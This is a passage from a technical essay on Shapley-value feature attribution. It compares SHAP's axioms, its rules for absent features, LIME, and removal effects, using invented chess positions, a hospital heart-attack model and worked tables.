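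### Why should only a feature's own effects count?

The simplest rule that violates consistency divides the difference between the output and the base value equally among the features that are present. In the invented position, each piece gets ⅓. This rule has local accuracy, missingness and symmetry. But suppose a second engine assigns C a value of −8 instead of −5 and is otherwise identical to the first. The full position is now worth −2, and each piece gets −⅔. A's attribution has fallen, although A has the same effect on every coalition as before. With Shapley values, only C's attribution changes, from −7 to −10, while A and B stay at 4.

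People also seem to reject equal division when the features clearly differ. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where the profit depended only on the best score. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and nothing, while an equal division would give each man $1.67, including the one who contributed nothing. They report that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods they tested.

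Marginality rules out some reasonable questions, such as what share of White's advantage comes from A. The answer depends on the size of the advantage, and therefore on the other pieces, so a rule for dividing the output into shares will generally be inconsistent. For example, when C goes from −5 to −8, A's rescaled removal effect goes from −0.6 to 0.75, although A's own effects haven't changed.

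The theorem needs local accuracy as much as its other premises. Casajus and Kohl point out that a rule that gives every feature zero satisfies symmetry and marginality. Removal effects and raw Banzhaf values are more useful and are also symmetric and consistent. Only local accuracy, the requirement of an exact sum, excludes them, so anyone who doubts that importance should be additive has no reason to accept the theorem's conclusion.

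### The older axioms

Shapley's own characterization, from 1953, did not use consistency. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives the standard modern version, which combines efficiency and symmetry with two other axioms. Linearity says that attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each model:

$$\phi_i(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha\,\phi_i(v) + \beta\,\phi_i(w)$$

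The null player axiom, also called the dummy axiom, gives zero to a feature that never changes any coalition's value:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \ \text{ for all } S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0$$

The null player axiom is easy to confuse with missingness. Missingness gives zero attribution to a captured queen, while the null player axiom gives zero to a pawn that is on the board but never affects the engine's score.

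The Shapley value is much quicker to derive from these axioms than from Young's. The derivation treats each interaction effect as a separate model. Features outside the interaction get zero by the null player axiom, and features inside it share the effect equally by symmetry. By linearity, each feature's attribution is the sum of its shares, which for A is 3 + 6/2 − 6/3 = 4. Of these axioms, the fixed order A, B, C violates only symmetry, and equal division violates only the null player axiom.

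Linearity is also useful in practice. Many models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, and Lundberg and colleagues explain each tree separately and add the attributions. But linearity is harder to justify as a requirement than the null player axiom, because it isn't obvious that credit should be additive across models.

Young's theorem assumes marginality instead of linearity and the null player axiom. Marginality requires that a feature with the same effects in $v$ and $w$ get the same attribution in both. The two older axioms together imply marginality. Such a feature has no effect in $v - w$, so the null player axiom gives it zero there, and by linearity its attributions in $v$ and $w$ are equal. Young considered marginality much weaker than those two axioms together and only slightly stronger than the null player axiom alone, but with efficiency and symmetry it implies linearity.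 Someone who objects to linearity would therefore also have to reject one of Young's premises.

### What consistency offers someone with one model

Most people who look at an explanation have one model and one input. Lundberg and colleagues argue that these people also need consistency, because without it a feature with a large attribution might matter less than one with a small attribution.

Consistency alone doesn't prevent a feature that contributes more from getting less. Suppose A in the invented position becomes worth one pawn more in every coalition. A now adds more than B to every coalition that contains neither of them, but the fixed order A, B, C gives 4 to A and 9 to B. Consistency, symmetry and local accuracy together rule this out, because they guarantee that a feature gets at least as much as another if it adds at least as much to every coalition that contains neither.

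Real features often don't meet that condition. In Spinnato's endgame, the rook on e4 gives White a slightly better chance than the rook on e3 when each is alone with the kings, but a slightly worse chance against the queen. Neither rook is better in both cases, so the requirements don't rank them directly. The rook on e3 has the higher Shapley value, by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a different weighting of the boards could reverse that order.

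The theorem needs far fewer comparisons when it is applied to a single model. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of the given game. A subgame counts only the members of one coalition, so all its values come from the original table. The axioms then don't have to hold for other models, although they still apply to artificial combinations of the table's values.

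Another characterization, which Casajus and Kohl credit to Roger Myerson, uses only the full position and its reduced boards. It requires local accuracy on each of those boards and balanced contributions, meaning that removing feature $j$ must change feature $i$'s attribution by as much as removing $i$ changes $j$'s. Only the Shapley value meets both requirements.

In the invented position, A's Shapley value is 6 without C and 4 with C, and C's is −5 without A and −7 with A. Each lowers the other's attribution by 2 pawns. Under the fixed order A, B, C, by contrast, A gets 3 with or without C, but adding A lowers C's attribution from −5 to −11. It is less clear why the changes should be equal when one piece is attacking and the other is blocking, and Casajus and Kohl themselves question whether the property is plausible.

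## What it means for a feature to be absent

Every proof that singles out the Shapley value starts with a value for every coalition of features. Those values depend on a rule for absence, which states what the model receives in place of an absent feature. The attributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ under every rule. The rule doesn't affect $v(N)$, the output for the actual input, but it can change the base value $v(\varnothing)$ and the values of the coalitions in between, and therefore the attributions.

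### Three rules

Write $x_S$ for the explained input's values on the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$. Sarpong and Commey list three standard rules. The fixed-reference rule takes the absent features' values from one chosen input $x'$, such as an average customer:

$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S,\ x'_{\bar S})$$

The marginal rule fills the gaps with values from a dataset, one row after another, and averages the outputs. With $X$ as a randomly drawn row,

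$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\ X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Every row contributes, even one that looks nothing like the explained input. The conditional rule uses only the rows that match the explained input on the features that are present:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The base value is $f(x')$ under the fixed-reference rule and the model's average output under the other two. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational".

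Because Shapley values are linear in the coalition values, the marginal rule gives the same attributions as using each row of the data as the fixed reference in turn and averaging the results. The marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent, since knowing some features then doesn't change the distribution of the rest. Fever and cough were independent because their four combinations were equally common, so both rules give the coalition values in that example.

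Both rules are in current use. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) adopts the marginal rule and notes that the conditional one requires estimating high-dimensional distributions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional rule standard and sets the marginal one aside. Both papers reasonably cite Lundberg and Lee for their choice. Lundberg and Lee defined coalition values by the conditional rule, then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical. Under that assumption, the conditional rule becomes the marginal one.

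### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The rules give different results when features are correlated. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) describes a hospital model that predicts heart attacks from two yes-or-no features, a high heart rate and obesity. The model outputs 1 for anyone with a high heart rate and 0 for everyone else, so obesity doesn't affect its output. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the patients have a high heart rate, half are obese, and 80% have both conditions or neither. The patient whose prediction is being explained has both, and the reference patient has neither.

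| | Fixed reference | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with no features | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with heart rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value with obesity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of heart rate** | **1** | **0.5** | **0.35** |
| **Attribution of obesity** | **0** | **0** | **0.15** |

The last two columns differ only in the value with obesity alone. Under the marginal rule, the heart rate comes from a random patient, so the average output is 0.5. Under the conditional rule, it comes from a random obese patient, and 80% of obese patients have a high heart rate. Under this rule, obesity adds 0.3 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. Each pair of attributions adds up exactly to the output minus the base value.

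In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider the limiting case of correlation, where two features always have the same value. The conditional rule gives each feature ¼, while the marginal rule gives ½ to the feature the model uses and 0 to the other.

For a linear model the extra credit has a simple formula. Suppose $f = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The marginal rule gives feature 1 its own term, $\beta_1 x_1$. The conditional rule, as Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows, gives

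$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Bigl(x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}\,x_2\Bigr) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2 x_1$$

If the model ignores feature 1, then $\beta_1 = 0$, but its attribution is still $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2 x_1$. In the hospital example, the correlation $\rho$ is 0.6. After rescaling, the patient's value for each feature is 1 and the heart rate coefficient is 0.5, so the formula again gives 0.15.

This is consistent with the null player axiom, which gives zero to a feature that never changes a coalition's value, because obesity changes a coalition's value from 0.5 to 0.8. The axiom holds for the table of coalition values, but people who rely on it usually want it to hold for the model.

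### Many Shapley values

In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi challenge the usual defence of SHAP. They point out that researchers have proposed many ways to produce the table of coalition values, and that the uniqueness theorem gives one list of attributions for each table. The axioms can therefore justify how the coalition values are averaged, but not the choice of those values.

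Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional rule gave nonzero attributions to the other seven as well. Attributions are also sensitive to small changes in the data when the conditional averages are estimated directly from it. If a little noise is added to every measurement, no two patients share a value for any feature, so conditioning on any feature leaves only the patient being explained. The first feature added then gets the whole difference between the model's output and the base value, and averaging over all orders makes the ten attributions equal. Counting similar values as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on the threshold for similarity.

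Their model $f = 100x + y$ shows a different problem. The data consist of three equally common inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101. But under the conditional rule, the attribution of $y$ falls from about 16 to about −8, because in these data $y = 0$ occurs only when $x = 1$, which adds 100 to the output.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the fixed-reference rule and prove that it is the only rule that meets a set of conditions stated in terms of the model itself. These include that an unused feature gets zero, that a change of units makes no difference, and that raising a feature never lowers its attribution if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. But this result takes the reference as given, and the attributions depend on which reference is used. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and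 Commey get attributions of (½, ½) when the reference is (0, 0) and (0, 1) when the reference is (1, 0).

The freedom to choose a reference can be useful. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so a reference applicant of the same age can be chosen to keep age out of the explanation. When no reference stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many, which is the marginal rule. This rule has two versions, because the values of the absent features can all come from the same row or each from a different one. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, the average of $x_1 x_2$ is 0.5 over real rows and 0.25 over mixed ones, so the two versions divide different totals among the features.

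### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule with an argument about causes. They distinguish a patient's actual heart rate from the number that someone enters into the model. Actual heart rates and obesity may influence each other, but typing a different heart rate into the model leaves the entry for obesity as it was. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore an average over the other inputs without any matching:

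$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\ X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The symbol $do$, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's practical shortcut was the right definition, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates made it worse.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional rule fundamentally flawed. With two features, its attributions are the average of those from two opposite causal assumptions, neither of which is supported by the correlation between the features. In the hospital example, obesity gets 0.3 under the assumption that it causes a high heart rate, and 0 under the assumption that a high heart rate causes obesity.

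That objection holds against reading the attributions as effects, but they can also describe what a person could predict. Someone who learns only that a patient is obese should expect an output of 0.8 instead of 0.5, whether or not obesity itself causes the difference.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right rule depends on the application. They tested the marginal rule on a model of loan defaults by ranking each applicant's features by attribution and resetting up to ten of them to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost inevitable because the model was linear in the log odds of default, so resetting a feature lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal attribution.

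Their other experiment is more informative. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a Lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because it gave credit to genes that the model had left out. However, the marginal ranking did about as well with a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

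Giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can mislead or inform, depending on what the reader wants to know. Michiels and colleagues imagine a court that uses a model with the same form as the hospital's, where the first feature is a record of reoffending and the second is race. If a defendant asks whether the model uses race, the attribution for race should be zero, as it is under the marginal rule. But Chen and colleagues note that a model can depend on a sensitive feature through correlated ones even after its developers exclude the sensitive feature, and a nonzero conditional attribution can reveal this.

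Michiels and colleagues suggest reporting both kinds of information by splitting each conditional attribution into a direct part and a part that comes from dependence between features. In the hospital example, obesity's 0.15 comes entirely from dependence, and heart rate's 0.35 is entirely direct. The direct parts sum to 0.35, but the marginal rule divides 0.5, so neither part alone has local accuracy.

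They prefer the conditional rule for the hospital because losing weight might lower the patient's heart rate, but we can't tell from the data whether it would. Obesity would get the same 0.15 if a third condition caused both features, and losing weight would then do nothing for the heart rate. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) deals with this by replacing observation with intervention on the real-world features. If the two features have a common cause, the attributions match the marginal ones, so obesity gets zero. If obesity raises the heart rate and this effect accounts for the whole correlation, obesity gets 0.15. The method requires knowing which features cause which.

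*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both common rules for handling absent features. The conditional rule needs a further model of how the features relate, and the marginal rule gives the model combinations of feature values unlike those in its training data. Rozenfeld, who favours the marginal rule, gives the example of someone under 16 who holds a driving licence as one such combination.

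### Taking pieces off the board

Spinnato uses a fixed-reference rule for chess, with an empty square as the reference value for every piece. This rule needs no data from other games. The conditional rule would have to average over real positions that have a given set of pieces on the same squares, and most sets would have few or no such positions.

When the reference for a piece is an empty square, the piece's attribution includes its full material value. A bishop stuck behind its own pawns may still get a large positive attribution, because having no bishop would be worse. To find out whether the bishop is well placed, a player would need to compare it with the same bishop on a typical square.

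The kings stay on every board, so each attribution describes what a piece adds given where the kings stand. In the endgame with two rooks against a queen, the pin on e4 exists only because White's king is on f3. The king gets no attribution, and the effect of the pin goes to the rooks and the queen.

Deleting the other pieces can produce an illegal position, because removing a piece that shields a king can leave that king in check when it is the opponent's turn. When the engine rejects a board, Spinnato gives the move to the other side. None of the eight boards in the endgame needs this, because it is White's turn and the rooks never attack Black's king. If it were Black's turn, removing the rook on e4 would let the queen attack White's king, so the protocol would give White the move on the two boards that have the queen but not that rook. The rook's attribution would then partly compare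 boards on which Black moves with boards on which White moves, so it would include some of the value of having the move, even though the turn is not a feature.

Switching sides doesn't help when both kings are in check. Spinnato gives such boards a value of 0.5, the same as a draw, to keep the attributions defined with as little bias as possible. Whether 0.5 is neutral depends on the position. In an invented example, White has a king on h4, a queen on d1 and a knight on d4, and Black has a king on d8 and a rook on a4. The knight blocks both the queen's line to Black's king and the rook's line to White's. Removing it leaves both kings in check, so the board gets 0.5, although a queen normally beats a rook.

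If a fairer value were 0.95, the fallback would be 0.45 too low. With the weights for three features, the knight's attribution would be 0.15 too high, and the queen's and rook's would each be 0.075 too low. The knight would get credit for preventing a draw that exists only because of the protocol. The sum would still be exact, as it is with any wrong coalition value.

*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on positions from grandmasters' games to predict the effect of removing a piece, in centipawns. It skips any piece whose removal makes the position illegal. In one position with White to move, a piece on g6 shields Black's king on h7 from a white piece on e4, so the piece on g6 gets no value. Spinnato's protocol would instead give Black the move and continue. About 1% of the values in the *PAWN* data were missing, either because removing the piece made the position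 illegal or because Stockfish behaved unpredictably when running on several processor cores.

Skipping illegal boards is a cleaner solution, but it suits removal effects better than Shapley values. A removal effect needs only one board besides the original, so skipping an illegal board leaves only one effect undefined. The Shapley formula uses every coalition's value in every feature's attribution, so a single missing value affects all the attributions.

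### Centipawns or winning chances

The coalition values also depend on the unit of the output. Suppose two white pieces are worth 300 centipawns each, alone or together, and the position is otherwise level. Spinnato's formula, an S-shaped curve, turns the scores into winning chances:

| White's extra pieces | Centipawns | Winning chance |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| either one | 300 | 0.75 |
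| both | 600 | 0.90 |

In centipawns, each piece adds 300 in either order, so there is no interaction. In winning chances, the piece added first adds 0.25 and the other only 0.15. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.20, and the pair has an interaction effect of 0.90 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.50 = −0.10. This interaction comes entirely from the curve that converts centipawns to winning chances.

Lichess has a good reason to use the curve anyway. Losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in a level position and hardly matters in one that is already won or lost, so equal differences in centipawns don't mean equal differences for a player. The same choice arises for any model that outputs a probability, because under this formula centipawns are log odds in another unit:

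$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.00368\,s$$

The choice of unit can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose white piece A is worth 200 centipawns alone, white piece B is worth 1,000 alone, and the two are worth 700 together because A obstructs B. Placing A first raises the score by 200 centipawns and placing it second lowers the score by 300, so A's Shapley value is −50 centipawns. In winning chances, placing A first adds 0.176, but placing it second subtracts only 0.046 because White is already winning, so A's Shapley value is +0.065. The conversion changes the size of A's effect on each board, and therefore how much that board contributes to the average, but not whether A helps or hurts there.

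"Winning chance" is also a loose name for the converted score, since a board with only the two kings gets 0.5 even though neither side can win. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), from the developers of the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero, explains that counting a draw as half a win turns the probability of winning into the expected score of the game.

The expected score depends on who is playing. Lichess bases its winning chances on games between players rated around 2300, and its curve gives White 0.59 for an advantage of one pawn. According to the Stockfish FAQ, a score of one pawn now means a 50% probability of winning. If nearly all the other games are draws, the expected score is about 0.75. A lone piece worth one pawn would therefore get an attribution of 0.09 on the Lichess curve and about 0.25 on a curve based on Stockfish's scale.

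## Which variations of the input the attributions describe

Once a rule for absence and a unit for the output are chosen, every coalition has a value. Attribution methods differ in which of these values they use and how much weight they give each one. SHAP uses boards with nearly all the pieces removed, while some other methods use only boards close to the actual position. People call all of these explanations "local".

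"Local" has at least three meanings. Van Batenburg uses it for any explanation of a model at one input, rather than of the model as a whole. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) also require a locally faithful explanation to match the model's behaviour near the explained input. In the strictest sense, a method is local only if it computes its attributions from small changes to the input, such as taking one piece off the board. SHAP is local in van Batenburg's sense, since every position gets its own attributions, but not in the strictest sense.

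### How LIME fits a linear model

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to be accurate near the explained input. It needs only the model's outputs and works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off random sets of features.
2. Get the model's output for each copy.
3. Give each copy the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the explained input and $\sigma$, the kernel width, controls how fast the weights fall.
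4. Select a small number of features and fit a linear model that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors. Its coefficients are the attributions.

Some of the copies are far from the input, so only the weights make the method local. The explained input has the largest weight, but it is only one of many points, and the best overall fit can differ from the model's output there if this reduces the errors elsewhere.

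The invented position shows how this happens. A and B are worth 3 pawns each and gain 6 more together, and C is worth −5 and blocks that gain. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, prove that when $D^2$ is the number of missing features, LIME's weighting is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

A very wide kernel gives $p = \tfrac12$, which treats all boards alike, and a narrow one brings $p$ close to 1. If the fit includes all three pieces and a free starting value, each coefficient is the piece's average effect over these random boards. A adds 3, plus 6 if B is there, minus 6 if B and C are both there, so

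$$\phi_A = \phi_B = 3 + 6p - 6p^2, \qquad \phi_C = -5 - 6p^2$$

The best-fitting starting value is $12p^3 - 6p^2$. The prediction for the full board is $1 + 12p(1-p)^2$, while the engine's value is 1.

| Chance of keeping each piece | Starting value | A | B | C | Prediction for the full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −6.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.89 | 3.54 | 3.54 | −9.86 | 1.11 |
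| approaching 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −11 | 1 |
| *Shapley values, for comparison* | 0 | 4 | 4 | −7 | 1 |

With $p = \tfrac12$, LIME gives the raw Banzhaf values and overestimates the position by 1.5 pawns. As the kernel narrows around the full board, this error disappears and the coefficients become the removal effects. But the starting value, which is the fit's estimate for the board with only the kings, rises to 6, while the real value is 0.

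In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measured LIME's error at the explained input. They trained neural networks with outputs between −1 and 1 on 16 datasets and explained ten inputs from each. LIME's linear model differed from the network's output in all 160 cases. The average gap per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was more than 1, which is half the distance between the two classes.

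Koriche and colleagues also fitted linear models that had as many coefficients as LIME's but had to match the output at the explained input. LIME often had a lower average error over the sampled inputs than these models, but this advantage came from missing the output at the explained input. The advantage was largest where LIME missed that output by the most (the correlation was 0.92).

This fault comes from LIME's fitting procedure rather than from locality, since the models of Koriche and colleagues are also local yet match the output exactly at the explained input. An explicit setting controls how local they are by fixing the chance that each yes-or-no feature changes, which was about 27% in the main experiment. As in LIME, their starting value is not fixed in advance.

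Narrow kernels cause a different problem when the copies come from all over the space. Tan and colleagues consider an image divided into 20 patches, with LIME's default width of 0.25. A copy with one patch missing has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and one with half the patches missing has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about one random copy in 50,000 has at most one patch missing, so nearly all the copies have almost no weight. LIME's penalty on large coefficients then dominates and pushes the attributions towards zero, and the result changes with the random seed. Tan and colleagues fix this by drawing copies close to the input. *ABLE* (2025), which treats stability as a requirement alongside accuracy near the input, lists several other LIME variants that change the sampling.

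### Shapley values from the same kind of fit

Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression like LIME's gives exactly the Shapley values if the weights are right. The regression has no penalty and no limit on the number of features, and it minimises

$$\sum_{\varnothing \ne S \ne N} \pi(|S|)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The weight $\pi(s)$, known as the Shapley kernel, depends only on the number of features present. It is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the regression must fit both exactly. This means that $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and that the base value and attributions sum to $v(N)$. Local accuracy is therefore a constraint on this regression but not on LIME's.

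Game theorists already knew a version of this result. Van Batenburg gives a full proof for explanations by using the two constraints to eliminate two unknowns, solving the remaining least-squares problem and checking that every coalition value has the same coefficient as in Shapley's formula.

With three pieces, the kernel gives a weight of ⅓ to each of the six boards between empty and full. Because the attributions must sum to 1, the prediction for the board without A is $1 - \phi_A$, which is exact when $\phi_A$ equals A's removal effect, 3. The prediction for the board with A alone is exact when $\phi_A$ equals A's lone value, also 3. The two targets count equally. For C, they are −5 and −11, which average −8. The averages for A, B and C are therefore 3, 3 and −8. They sum to −2, which is 3 short of the required total, so the least-squares solution adds 1 to each, giving 4, 4 and −7.

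Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values, runs this regression on a sample of the coalitions. In their experiments, it needed fewer model evaluations than sampling feature orderings to reach similar accuracy.

The kernel treats both ends of the range alike. With 14 removable pieces, about the most that Spinnato can handle exactly, the total weight of all boards with $s$ pieces left is

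$$\binom{14}{s}\,\pi(s) = \frac{13}{s\,(14-s)}$$

This is the same for one piece left as for one piece missing. The table compares the resulting shares with those of a LIME kernel that keeps each piece with probability 0.9:

| Pieces left | Number of boards | Share of weight, Shapley kernel | Share of weight, LIME kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14 | 17% | 36% |
| 12 | 91 | 9% | 26% |
| 7 | 3,432 | 4% | 0.02% |
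| 2 | 91 | 9% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 14 | 17% | almost 0 |

LIME puts another 23% on the actual position, which the Shapley regression has to match exactly.

The formula that averages over orders leads to the same conclusion. A piece is equally likely to arrive first, last or anywhere in between, so its effect on the actual board, where it arrives last, has a weight of 1/14, the same as its effect on a board with only the kings, where it arrives first. The actual board's weight falls as the number of removable pieces grows, from 1/3 with three pieces to 1/30 with the 30 of the starting position.

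People often compare LIME and Kernel SHAP directly because both fit a linear model to altered inputs. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, gives each method 200 altered copies of an input. But LIME, with a kernel width of 0.1, adds random noise to the input's values, while Kernel SHAP replaces some of them with baseline values. LIME's attributions therefore describe small shifts in the features and Kernel SHAP's describe replacing them, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. Koriche and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out of their comparison partly for this reason.

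### Credit from far away

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object that Shapley values "are not purely local measures". In their example, the model is $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ when a further feature, which works as a switch, is negative, and $a_3x_3 + a_4x_4$ when it is positive. Take an input with a negative switch. Features 3 and 4 have no effect on the output there, and small changes to them make no difference. Yet if the features are independent, feature 3 gets

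$$\phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{switch positive})\;a_3\,\bigl(x_3 - \mathbb{E}[X_3]\bigr)$$

In half of all orders, feature 3 comes before the switch. The switch's value is then still random and sometimes positive, so adding feature 3 changes the average output. Neither correlated features nor estimation errors cause this. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME has the same fault.

The invented position also has a switch, because C turns off the attack. A's Shapley value still includes an extra pawn from boards where C is gone. Whether this is an error depends on the question. Someone who asks what A is doing right now would not want it included, but a player might well want A's value to include an attack that starts as soon as C leaves its square.

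Amoukou and Brunel's method groups inputs for which the same features matter and measures how much predictive accuracy drops in each group without a given feature. This keeps distant inputs out of the calculation, but the numbers describe a group and don't divide up the model's output for any single input.

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a feature gets the same attribution near a boundary and far from it. The model outputs $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, and both features follow a standard normal distribution. At $x_2 = 2$, the output is 8 for every positive $x_1$, and the Shapley value of $x_1$ under the marginal rule is 3.75. The value is the same at $x_1 = 0.01$, where a decrease of 0.01 would change the output to −4, as at $x_1 = 3$, where the same change in output would take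 a decrease of 3. LIME's attribution is also the same at both points.

Neighbourhood SHAP instead fills in absent features mostly with values from data near the explained input. The attribution of $x_1$ then shrinks as $x_1$ moves away from zero. The base value and the attributions still add up exactly to the model's output, but the base value is now the average output in the neighbourhood, so the attributions explain why the output for this input differs from that average. As the neighbourhood narrows, this difference shrinks, and in the limit every attribution is zero.

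Fitting a linear model near the input can have the same problem. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that when $x_1$ was slightly below zero, such a fit gave $x_2$ a positive attribution, although $x_2$ lowers the output whenever $x_1$ is negative. The neighbourhood used for the fit was small but still included points where $x_1$ was positive.

### Removing one piece from the actual board

A piece's removal effect depends only on the actual position and the position without that piece. Sarpong and Commey describe the image version, which covers one patch at a time, as a feature's contribution to the full set, ignoring all other coalitions. Removing one piece is the smallest possible change when pieces can only be on or off the board. A chess player might consider moving a pawn one square a smaller change, but neither removal effects nor Spinnato's Shapley values consider such moves. The removal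 effects for 14 pieces require 15 engine evaluations, while the exact Shapley values require 16,384.

However, removal effects may not sum to the output minus the base value. In the invented position, they are 3, 3 and −11, which total −5 instead of 1. An additive explanation with an exact sum predicts $f(x) - \phi_i$ for the board without piece $i$, which is correct only if $\phi_i$ is that piece's removal effect. So it can be right about the removal of each piece only when the removal effects happen to have the required sum. Here they fall 6 pawns short, so any attributions that sum to 1 must be wrong by at least 6 pawns in total over the three boards with one piece removed. The Shapley values are off by 1 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C.

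Large removal effects can also mislead readers about who is winning. *The REAL value of chess pieces*, by the developer of the browser extension LiChess Tools, describes the results of a command in the extension that calculates these effects with Stockfish. In one puzzle that White wins, Black's pieces had very high values because Black's position would collapse if any one of them were removed. Someone who added up the values might conclude that Black was ahead, but the values made sense as the effects of removing one piece at a time. Later in the same puzzle, White was ahead by about 10 with one particular pawn on the board and would only have drawn without it.

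Removal effects can also miss pieces that back each other up. Suppose two pieces guard against the same mate and either one is enough. Removing just one changes nothing, so both get zero, although removing both loses the game. Both get credit under the Shapley value, because each is added before the other in half of the orders and prevents the mate. In this case, the Shapley value is more useful because it also considers positions that differ from the original by more than one piece.

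A player who wants to know how much the evaluation would change if they lost a certain rook should look at its removal effect. Someone who wants to divide the evaluation among the pieces, or compare the totals for two groups of pieces, needs numbers that add up, and these depend partly on boards that will never occur in the game. An exact SHAP calculation already evaluates every board with one piece missing, so a chess program could show the removal effects next to the Shapley values without evaluating any more boards.

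## What an exact sum says about the model's behaviour

The Shapley values of the invented position add up to the engine's evaluation, but they incorrectly predict what happens when any one of the three pieces is removed. Whether this makes them unfaithful depends on the standard. The weakest standard is local accuracy, which concerns only the explained input. A stricter standard requires the explanation to predict the outputs for other coalitions too. A more practical one is that someone with only the explanation can correctly answer questions about the model, such as whether White would be winning without a certain black piece.

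*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which standard to use. People can read a list of attributions as a forecast of how the output would change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the most important features, and each reading needs a different test.

### Predicting the other boards

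The table compares the engine's values for the invented position with the predictions of two lists that both add up exactly. One list has the Shapley values, and the other has the value of each piece when only it and the kings are on the board.

| Pieces | Engine | Prediction from 4, 4, −7 | Error | Prediction from 3, 3, −5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
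| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| A, B | 12 | 8 | −4 | 6 | −6 |
| A, C | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| B, C | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values are right on only two of the eight boards, the empty one and the full one, where local accuracy guarantees it. Their squared errors sum to 24, the lowest total possible for any list with an exact sum, because with three features the regression that produces Shapley values weights the other six boards equally. The squared errors of the lone values sum to 36.

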